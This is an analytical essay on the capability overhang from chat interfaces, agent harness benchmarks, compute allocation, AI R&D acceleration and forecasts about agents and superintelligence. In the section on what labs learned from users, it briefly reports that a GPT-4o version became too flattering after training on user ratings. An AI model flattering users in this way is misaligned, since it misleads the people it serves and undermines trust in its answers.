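Mollick used this study to argue in One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* (2026) that a large part of the capability overhang comes from how people interact with AI, and that the chat interface, rather than the work, seemed to be the obstacle.

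The study doesn't establish that. All of its participants used the same chatbot, so there was no other interface to compare it with. The researchers inferred mental load from the text rather than measuring it, and they say their design can't show cause and effect. If someone understood part of the valuation poorly, that could have caused both a confused conversation and a bad grade. Even if long, wandering replies did lower the grades, OpenAI could train the model to write shorter ones and keep the chat window.

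Mollick's own examples are better evidence. In one, he used his phone to ask Claude to check whether a graph in one of his presentations was out of date. Claude, working on his computer, opened the presentation, looked for newer data and replaced the old graph with one from a paper he had linked to. It got stuck once, when a website blocked a download. Clearer writing in a plain chat window would not have changed the slide, because the model needed access to his files.

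### Any harness and a better harness

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best early evidence on what a harness adds. They argued that agents, like people, need software interfaces designed for them, and built one for fixing bugs. The interface showed the model about 100 lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that would cause syntax errors.

On 300 problems from SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved just under 3% when it received the relevant files and had to write the repair in one go. It solved 11% when it could work through an ordinary command line, and 18% with the new, specially designed interface. Being able to act and see the result at all multiplied its success rate by about four, and the new interface raised it by roughly another 60%.

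These were large relative gains for a model that nobody had retrained, but they started from a very low base. The agent was still a poor programmer, failing on more than four problems in five.

Later tests mostly compare one harness with another, and their results vary widely. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The Princeton group behind it had been testing all models with its own standard harness, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported results for several Claude models running in Anthropic's harness instead.

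| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score, to 78%, when it ran with Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent. With a third, more general harness, it scored only 33%. The Claude Code run was also cheaper. It cost $87, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent in its entry for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, also pointed out mistakes in the marking. Correcting them raised the 78% to 95%, but that further rise had nothing to do with the harness.

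The test has just 45 tasks, so chance could easily explain why Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, but it can't plausibly explain a difference of 36 points. The Princeton group offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, in which case part of the gain comes from training. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Opus 4.5 scored lower with CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1 did, which suggests that CORE-Agent was a poor fit for the newer model.

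METR (2026) found no such advantage for the same model. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own harness, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. To check whether the differences were real, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which hints that it did worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

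METR checked some obvious explanations for the null result. It corrected runs that had failed for technical reasons and gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the estimate. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, which might suit the Codex harness better. Earlier, less thorough tests with other models had found no major improvement either.

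Some behavior from chat remained in the transcripts. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report to a user who didn't exist and offered to do more. METR thought the lack of a user might even be making the model perform worse. It also noted that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, so the companies may not have designed these harnesses to run for long stretches without supervision.

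For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published an analysis plan and then tested five recent models with three harnesses on questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. That is the largest difference among many comparisons, so the typical one must be smaller.

These tests suggest that a badly matched harness can leave much of a model's ability unused, while an elaborate one may add little to a simple one that works. ReAct already offers far more than a chat window, since it lets the model run programs, read the errors and try again for hours, so METR's null result doesn't mean that harnesses are unimportant.

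Even a good harness may not use all of a model's ability. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that on a test that gives agents ten hours to improve a language model by further training, some recent agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score better, though this could partly be because agents that were doing well had more reason to continue.

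### What had to wait for training

METR (2024) found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 (post-training) had raised its performance on a set of fairly easy agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the whole step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried better prompts, better tools and extra computation for choosing between possible actions, and got a smaller improvement.

Aschenbrenner used METR's results as evidence for unhobbling. In his summary, GPT-4 scored 5% as a base model, 20% with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later post-training, tools and harnesses. He was right that the base model had far more potential than its first version showed. But a user in early 2023 couldn't have reached nearly 40% by using the model outside the chat window, because much of the improvement depended on training that OpenAI hadn't yet done.

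The 2025 time horizons support the same conclusion. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about five times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and using Claude Code instead of ReAct did not measurably raise the Opus 4.5 estimate.

Neither estimate is precise. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the figure of just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably too low, since the model succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. The true increase could therefore be much smaller or larger than fivefold. It also includes any improvement in pretraining, so it measures the contribution of better models overall, not of post-training alone.

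### An overhang that grew with the models

A better product wouldn't have got much more independent work out of GPT-4 in 2023. Auto-GPT already let the model use tools and work in a loop, yet the best GPT-4 agent on the WebArena benchmark completed only about one task in seven. SWE-agent showed in 2024 that there was more to gain in programming, but not enough for most people to hand over whole jobs. Tools and a loop added a lot to what a model could do in a single reply, but the gains were still small compared with what an employer would want.

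Interface losses were probably the larger part of the overhang at that stage, at least for the advice and writing that made up most of ChatGPT's use. The drop in simulated conversations was more than a third, and the medical results suggest that some real conversations go much worse. But the chat window causes only part of these losses. People can avoid some of them by writing a complete request, and companies can reduce others by training models to ask questions and give shorter answers.

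Of the three, training gains mattered most for long jobs, and they also made harnesses more useful. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 could reproduce most of the papers on CORE-Bench in a suitable harness. In a plain chat window, a person would have had to run all the code and paste in the errors. This fits Cotra and Piper's scratchpad argument, because the tools helped more once the model knew how to use them.

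Companies have since put agents into products that anyone can use, so more of the remaining overhang comes from how people use AI. OpenAI reports that its typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as its typical user. That figure measures computation rather than useful results, and OpenAI benefits when people use more computation. Many people don't need an agent when they only want a quick answer. But very few of OpenAI's individual users used Codex in June 2026, although agents could already finish some tasks that take a skilled person many hours. For someone who only chats, the largest unused ability is now probably in jobs they have never thought to give to an AI.

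## Did the concentration on chatbots slow or speed capability progress?

People who leave an agent unused lose the work it could have done, but this doesn't necessarily delay the next model. To find out whether the focus on chatbots delayed better models, one would have to compare what happened with a hypothetical history in which the same companies had the same money from late 2022 but put much more of it into agents or other designs.

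Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed if companies had not concentrated on chatbots. There has been only one AI industry, and its companies copy one another. The few that took another course also differed from the chatbot companies in money, staff and timing. Adept, for example, worked on agents from the start but had far less money than OpenAI.

Google may be another case. Alberto argues in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that Google DeepMind stayed out of the race to automate AI research with coding agents because Demis Hassabis, who led it until August 2026, preferred world models. Alberto calls this informed speculation. Google did trail in coding in spring 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini as a coding tool. But even if Alberto is right,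 a few months of weak coding tools are weak evidence against focusing on world models, which might take ten years to produce results.

The comparison also holds the labs' funding fixed, although chatbots helped them raise it. Whether the labs used their resources well is therefore a separate question from whether chatbots gave them more.

### Computing power for users and for research

The most measurable drawback of a popular chatbot is that answering its users takes computing power. A chip doing this work, which developers call inference, can't train a model or run an experiment at the same time.

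| Company and period | Training and research | Serving users | Share for serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at most 34% |
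| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 figures from press reports and estimated the even split for 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In another analysis, Epoch AI assumed that 40% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference. The Anthropic rows use estimates from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These estimates include free users under serving and Anthropic's own use of Claude under research. Epoch AI compiled the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from documents the companies published before listing their shares.

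These shares limit how much computing power serving users can have taken from research. If OpenAI had served nobody in 2025 and kept all its chips, it would have had twice as much computing power for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a doubling equals six months of growth. With the 2024 split, OpenAI would have had about 45% more computing power for research, which equals roughly three months of growth.

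Chatbots probably diverted less computing power from research than their total use suggests, because a company selling agents would have needed computing power to serve those too. Second Thoughts points out that a software engineer running several agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. In 2026 agents helped cause a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's supply of tokens was growing by a factor of three to four a year, and demand by a factor of about ten.

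Extra chips would mainly have gone to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers use most of their research computing power to test ideas, generate training data and train models they never release. More experiments might well have led to better agents sooner, but nobody can tell which discoveries the labs missed.

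### Staff, training and unusual ideas

There are no good figures for how many researchers moved from long-term work to chat products. The main evidence is testimony from one company, such as the accounts current and former OpenAI employees gave around the time of the code red.

OpenAI's lack of focus also went well beyond chat. Second Thoughts lists plans for videos, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network. ChatGPT's huge audience made many of these ideas more attractive, but a successful company without a chatbot could have been just as unfocused.

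A more specific drawback of the focus on chatbots was the effort spent training models to give pleasing replies. Training on users' ratings made GPT-4o more popular without making it much better at science or reasoning, so that effort did little for agents. But OpenAI was developing its reasoning models in the same period, so chat at most took some people and chips away from that work.

The value of the unusual designs that companies didn't try is even harder to estimate. Jerry Tworek's account of why labs avoid them is plausible, and the two neolabs that openly reject the usual approach have raised only about $2 billion between them. But they raised it after language models had become a large business. Chatbots may have reduced the share of funding that went to other designs while increasing the amount those designs received.

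### Did chat pay for better models?

The main argument that chatbots sped up progress is that they paid for larger models and more experiments. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this as a flywheel in which revenue buys more computing power. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025.

During the chatbot years, customers paid for only a small part of the research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, and serving its paying customers cost $1.02 billion. The remaining $140 million would have covered about 12% of what it spent on computing power for training, research and its own use. In the first half of 2026, with agents selling well, it had nearly $14 billion left after serving costs, more than twice what it spent on that computing power in the same period.

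OpenAI relied much more on chat subscriptions, and it couldn't pay for its research from revenue either. It spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Its revenue that year was roughly $13 billion. The spending probably includes staff pay in shares, so the cash shortfall was smaller, but most of the money still had to come from sources other than revenue.

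Chat therefore helped mainly by persuading investors. Second Thoughts argues that much of what a boom needed was in place before ChatGPT. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could easily switch to AI designs. ChatGPT gave investors a reason to pay for the switch. According to Epoch AI, revenue and funding together let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole did.

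The cost of serving users and the money chat brought in come from the same business, so only the net effect should count. Suppose serving takes a share s of a lab's computing power, and chat multiplies the lab's total computing power by m. Chat leaves more for research if

m(1 − s) > 1.

If s is one half, chat has to double the total for research to have as much as it would without chat. At OpenAI's rate of growth, bringing the expansion forward by six months would do that. Bringing it forward by a year would quadruple the total and give research twice as much as it would have without chat. This assumes that a lab without a chatbot would have served no users, which favours the case against chat.

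Six months is a modest requirement. Coding agents became a large business only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT. Something else might have excited investors in the meantime, since image generators had already started a smaller boom by late 2022. Investors also sometimes fund a lab without a product, as they did with Safe Superintelligence, though by then they had seen what ChatGPT could do. On balance, chat probably gave the labs more computing power for research than they would otherwise have had.

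The labs may not have used the money well. After ChatGPT started the boom, OpenAI could in principle have kept running a simple chatbot and put more of its new resources into agents.

### What the labs learned from users

Hundreds of millions of users also supply data and find faults, but their data can cause faults too. Users noticed that one version of GPT-4o was too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it soon after release. Users' ratings had helped to cause the problem.

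Chat data is less useful for training agents. It records what people want and which replies they like, but rarely the steps someone took to finish the job. For example, a chat about a trip to Lisbon usually ends before anyone opens the airline's website.

How much the concentration on chatbots affected capability progress depends on whether agents have to learn from real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about this. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects agents to learn how to handle unusual cases largely by doing real work inside organisations. That would limit the speed of progress, because developers have to wait for the data and people don't like being test subjects. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks agents might learn most of what they need from simulations and from use inside AI companies.

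If Narayanan is right, the chatbot years delayed agents by postponing the experience they needed, whereas Cotra's view implies that what the public was using mattered much less. Progress since then supports Cotra on programming, where labs can create practice tasks and use the resulting agents themselves. The evidence is weaker for jobs such as booking travel, where mistakes are costly and harder to detect. Narayanan noted that OpenAI's Deep Research was more useful than a shopping agent partly because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase.

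Today's agents also run on models that developers trained for conversation, but this is weak evidence that the years of chat products helped. OpenAI could already train a model to follow instructions before ChatGPT came out, with fairly little human feedback. A lab that wanted agents would have had good reason to do the same training.

### How a delay can look like acceleration

If products deliver only part of what models can do, visible progress can speed up a great deal without any change in the underlying rate. Suppose U is the time horizon a company's best model could reach with good tools, and f is the fraction of it that the company's products deliver. Users then get

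D = f × U.

Suppose U doubles every seven months throughout, and products deliver an eighth of it. Over 14 months, the company then removes the limit completely. The number of doublings in D over those 14 months is

14/7 + log₂ 8 = 2 + 3 = 5.

| Month | What the model could do | Fraction delivered | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 16 min | 1/8 | 2 min |
| 0 | 1 h 4 min | 1/8 | 8 min |
| 7 | 2 h 8 min | about 1/3 | 45 min |
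| 14 | 4 h 16 min | all | 4 h 16 min |
| 28 | 17 h 4 min | all | 17 h 4 min |

From month 0 to month 14, delivered ability doubles every 2.8 months. Someone who saw only the products might conclude that AI research had become 2.5 times as fast. After month 14, no unused ability is left to release, so the doubling time goes back to seven months.

In this example, users were 21 months behind what the models could do, but progress in the models' capabilities did not slow. The starting fraction of an eighth is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

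The same arithmetic applies to training. If labs had neglected to train models on long tasks, the models might have improved very quickly once that training began, and then more slowly when the easy gains ran out. The rapid improvement would appear in tests of the models as well as in the products.

### How fast have models improved?

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), citing Nature, reported that they doubled about every three months in 2024.

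Later estimates also point to faster growth. The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every six months. Over the following year, it rose to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of a little over three months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that this doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five months, and it could be longer still if METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too low. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but suggests that letting models do more computation on each task may be speeding it up temporarily.

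Epoch AI's capability index uses a much wider range of tests. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and tests on one scale, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In a simple version, a model with capability C has an expected score on a test of difficulty D of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting this formula to many results at once gives every model a score, even if it took only some of the tests.

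In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had been rising by about 15 points a year since roughly April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The estimated change came a few months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but the date is approximate because it is based on so few leading models. The index's scale is also arbitrary, so doubling the points gained each year doesn't necessarily mean that useful ability grew twice as fast.

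Anthropic seems to have sped up again since then. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as finding as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

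Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change.

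Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index may also exaggerate real improvement, since it uses tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another METR caution, that growth may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, when companies were focused on chatbots. If that focus slowed progress, some of the later acceleration could be a recovery, but METR did not name chatbots as a cause.

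Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, although AI wrote more than 75% of its production code. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in the monthly rate wasn't statistically significant. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

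A 30% increase over about six months is also compatible with a real but modest acceleration, and it is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. DeepMind's judgement relied partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that by the end of November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the recent leap in Google's models to AI's help in building AI. He may have had newer evidence, but he was also promoting the company's products.

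### What could explain the faster pace?

Companies' move from chat to agents can explain why AI products improved so suddenly in 2025 and 2026, but not why METR's measurements did. METR was already testing models in a harness when most people could use them only through chat, so that change alone should have caused little or no sudden improvement in its results.

Faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the latest acceleration at Anthropic either. METR was confident about this.

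If better algorithms drove progress more than larger training runs did, the money chatbots attracted for those runs mattered less than it seems, and any attention researchers diverted to chatbots mattered more. But labs find better algorithms by running experiments, and the money could have helped pay for those experiments too.

Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI itself, with a great deal of uncertainty. At 1.9 times the old pace, all other causes, including any recovery from the chatbot years, would account for an increase of only about 18%. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered employees' estimates very weak evidence.

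The earlier acceleration, from 2024, is harder to explain. Labs may have neglected training on long tasks and then caught up, or reasoning models may have been a new invention that nobody could have used much sooner. Growth rates alone fit both explanations equally well, because both predict faster progress once the new training begins. A return to the old rate would be some evidence of catching up, but no such slowdown had appeared by late 2026, and AI's help with research might now hide one.

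OpenAI has published more direct evidence, a graph of its models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts new text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing between eight equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Over much of that period, METR's estimated time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from four minutes to more than two hours.

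This is the strongest evidence that chat might have delayed agents. It suggests that OpenAI could have trained a base model about as good as GPT-4's to do much longer tasks, if it had known how. But Toby Ord suspects that the flat part of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. Models also became much cheaper to run after GPT-4, which made it easier to train them on many attempts at each task.

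OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released o1 in September 2024, so the focus on chat could have delayed reasoning models by at most about two years. The delay was probably much shorter, because researchers needed time to find the method, and OpenAI found it while ChatGPT was growing faster than almost any earlier product. A delay of several months seems plausible, but no evidence is precise enough to confirm it or rule it out.

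Even a short delay could have a lasting effect now that agents help with AI research. Suppose coding agents double the speed of progress, and the focus on chat made them arrive six months late. The labs would have worked at half the possible speed for those six months, which would leave them three months behind where they would otherwise have been.

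## How did forecasts treat the move from chatbots to agents, and how have they fared?

Several people made public forecasts about agents before agents worked well, and enough time has passed to check many of them. The forecasters mostly agreed about what chatbots couldn't do, but disagreed about whether developers could soon remove those limits or would first need a new kind of AI.

### Chatbots that become coworkers

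Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (June 2024) forecast that by 2027 AI would be more like a coworker than a chatbot. It described a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, messages its colleagues and completes projects that would take a person weeks. Aschenbrenner thought three changes would produce such a worker. Models would learn about an employer from very long prompts, much as a new employee reads the company's documents. They would also learn to plan and correct themselves over much longer stretches of reasoning, and they would use a computer as a person does.

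The second and third changes came quickly. OpenAI released o1 three months after the essay and Operator four months after that. By late 2026, agents could finish some tasks that take a person a working week. Aschenbrenner also suspected that this might not require a much better base model than GPT-4, which fits OpenAI's later perplexity graph. The first change has gone more slowly. Agents can read a company's files and keep notes, but they don't get to know a workplace the way a person does in a month.

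Aschenbrenner allowed for the possibility that people would be stuck with "merely expert chatbots". That hasn't happened, but the drop-in worker hasn't arrived either, and his forecast has a year left. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which its author drafted with help from Claude, graded eight of the essay's predictions in mid-2026. It rated three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind. The best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. The prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work of an AI researcher, would arrive by 2027 was still open.

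*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made more detailed predictions. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. They also predicted that coding agents would begin to change programming, though they would be unreliable and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. The forecasters later judged these predictions broadly correct in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and the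 agent struggled to attract users.

Later in the scenario, agents automate coding around the start of 2027, which speeds up AI research and leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by the end of the year. The forecasters compared actual progress with the scenario on measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

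If the scenario places an event m months after its publication, and progress runs at a fraction p of the predicted pace, the event should come after

m / p

months. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, so at 65% the automation of coding would come after about 32 months, in December 2027. Superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

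The overall figure of 65% combines very different results. The forecasters expected the best score on a version of SWE-bench to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat their prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a pace of 75%.

### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot since then. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030" and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

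In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance. The forecasters now expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive during 2027. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

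Progress was behind the scenario on other measures from the same autumn. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability in the company's own research grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. A version of the group's model that matched the scenario's speed had predicted an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at four hours.

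The measures disagree partly because one tracks how fast Anthropic's scores on well-specified tests are rising, while the others track the length of the jobs that agents can do reliably. METR's report also covers only one company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. 2027 looks possible, but the forecasters seem too confident in it, given how much depends on the withheld evidence.

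### Forecasts of a plateau

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, forecast in March 2025 that progress with the current approach would level off before AGI. He expected someone to find what was missing, probably in the 2030s. Until then, he thought, reinforcement learning would turn language models into reliable tools for particular tasks, but their skills wouldn't carry over well to work that is hard to check. Models also wouldn't learn a general ability to stay on track, so the computation needed would rise steeply as tasks got longer.

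Ruthenis was right that progress would be uneven. The fastest gains came in programming and mathematics, while METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed in November 2026 were useful. But he seems to have underestimated how far models would get on work that a computer can check. The models' time horizon grew roughly 40-fold, from about an hour in February 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. This doesn't refute his point about computation, because companies' spending on computation also grew very quickly.

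People who share his view argue that AI's mathematical results come from applying known methods very persistently and contain few new concepts. If so, an AI could automate much of today's AI research without finding a better approach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes their argument harder to believe, since mathematicians had tried the methods they knew for over a century. Still, a proof can be new without containing ideas useful elsewhere.

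Other forecasters predicted a plateau from the shape of the curve alone. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would slow. The next model was already well off the predicted path, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander accepts that exponential growth always ends, but points out that forecasters often expect it to end around the time they make the forecast. Solar power forecasters made the same mistake year after year.

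### A decade of agents

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He thought it would take about ten years to fix their problems, including poor memory, weak computer use and an inability to keep learning. He had just written nanochat, a small open-source program for training a chatbot, and had found coding agents of little use because its code was too unlike the code they were trained on.

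By March 2026, Karpathy said he had hardly typed a line of code since December. He had also left an agent to experiment on nanochat for about two days, and it found around 20 changes that together cut training time by about 11%.

Karpathy's account of coding agents was out of date within months, on the same project he had used as an example. His ten-year forecast, however, was about agents that could work like an employee, and most employees don't get a score after every attempt, as an agent tuning a training program does. He was probably too pessimistic about programming, but it is too early to say whether he was wrong about other work.

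In December 2025, Patel argued that agents couldn't replace most workers until they could learn on the job, as people do. He expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning during 2026, but thought agents might take another five to ten years to match people at it.

Agents proved very valuable without this ability. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 came partly from products that relied on notes and long prompts. But agents have struggled with unfamiliar and poorly specified work, which fits Patel's argument well.

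Patel now expects faster progress in AI research. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying on 13 November 2026 that AI might match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his reasoning, which is that AI research resembles mathematics because both contain many fairly easy discoveries that nobody has had the persistence to make.

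Patel could be right both that AI research will soon speed up and, as he argued earlier, that most work still requires learning on the job. An AI company can run thousands of experiments with measurable results, and improving AI research is valuable enough to justify building special training for it. A biology laboratory with its own way of preparing slides has neither advantage.

### Being wrong about agents or about their effects

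Forecasts about agents cover both when agents will be able to do a given job and what will happen once they can. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Kokotajlo and colleagues did well on the first kind in 2025 and have had mixed results on the second. They titled the early-2026 part of their scenario "Coding Automation", which was close to what happened. But they also predicted that the Chinese government would be consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they saw no sign of it. They had also overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, which made their predictions of later speed-ups too high.

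Even a perfect forecast of coding agents wouldn't settle whether they will cause an intelligence explosion, in which better AI produces better AI ever faster. In Noahpinion's summary of the economic objection, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. To cause an intelligence explosion, agents would have to improve research faster than it gets harder. METR's findings suggest that this is happening at Anthropic for now, but don't show how long it can continue.

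Forecasts can also be wrong about economic effects, because companies take time to adopt what agents can do. Aschenbrenner expected this delay. He thought connecting early agents to a company's systems would take so much tedious work that drop-in workers might arrive first, and that much of the economic gain would then come at once. In mid-2026 the scorecard found revenue well short of the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, and Anthropic's third-quarter sales still came to an annual rate of only $68 billion.

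In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander forecasts AI's ability and its use separately. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it reaches that level of ability. A single forecast date for "AI replacing office workers" combines these two uncertain periods without showing how long each will last.

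### If agents need a new approach

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that even if AGI requires an invention as important as the transformer, that invention might come soon. He is responding to the many sceptics who believe that language models will never become AGI and conclude that AGI must be a long way off.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last comparable invention came t years ago, the chance of waiting more than another T years is

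t / (t + T).

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than nine years for its successor is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the successor has a 25% chance of arriving within three. By the same method, another advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. These dates are barely later than those of people who expect language models to be enough. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI is beginning to help them.

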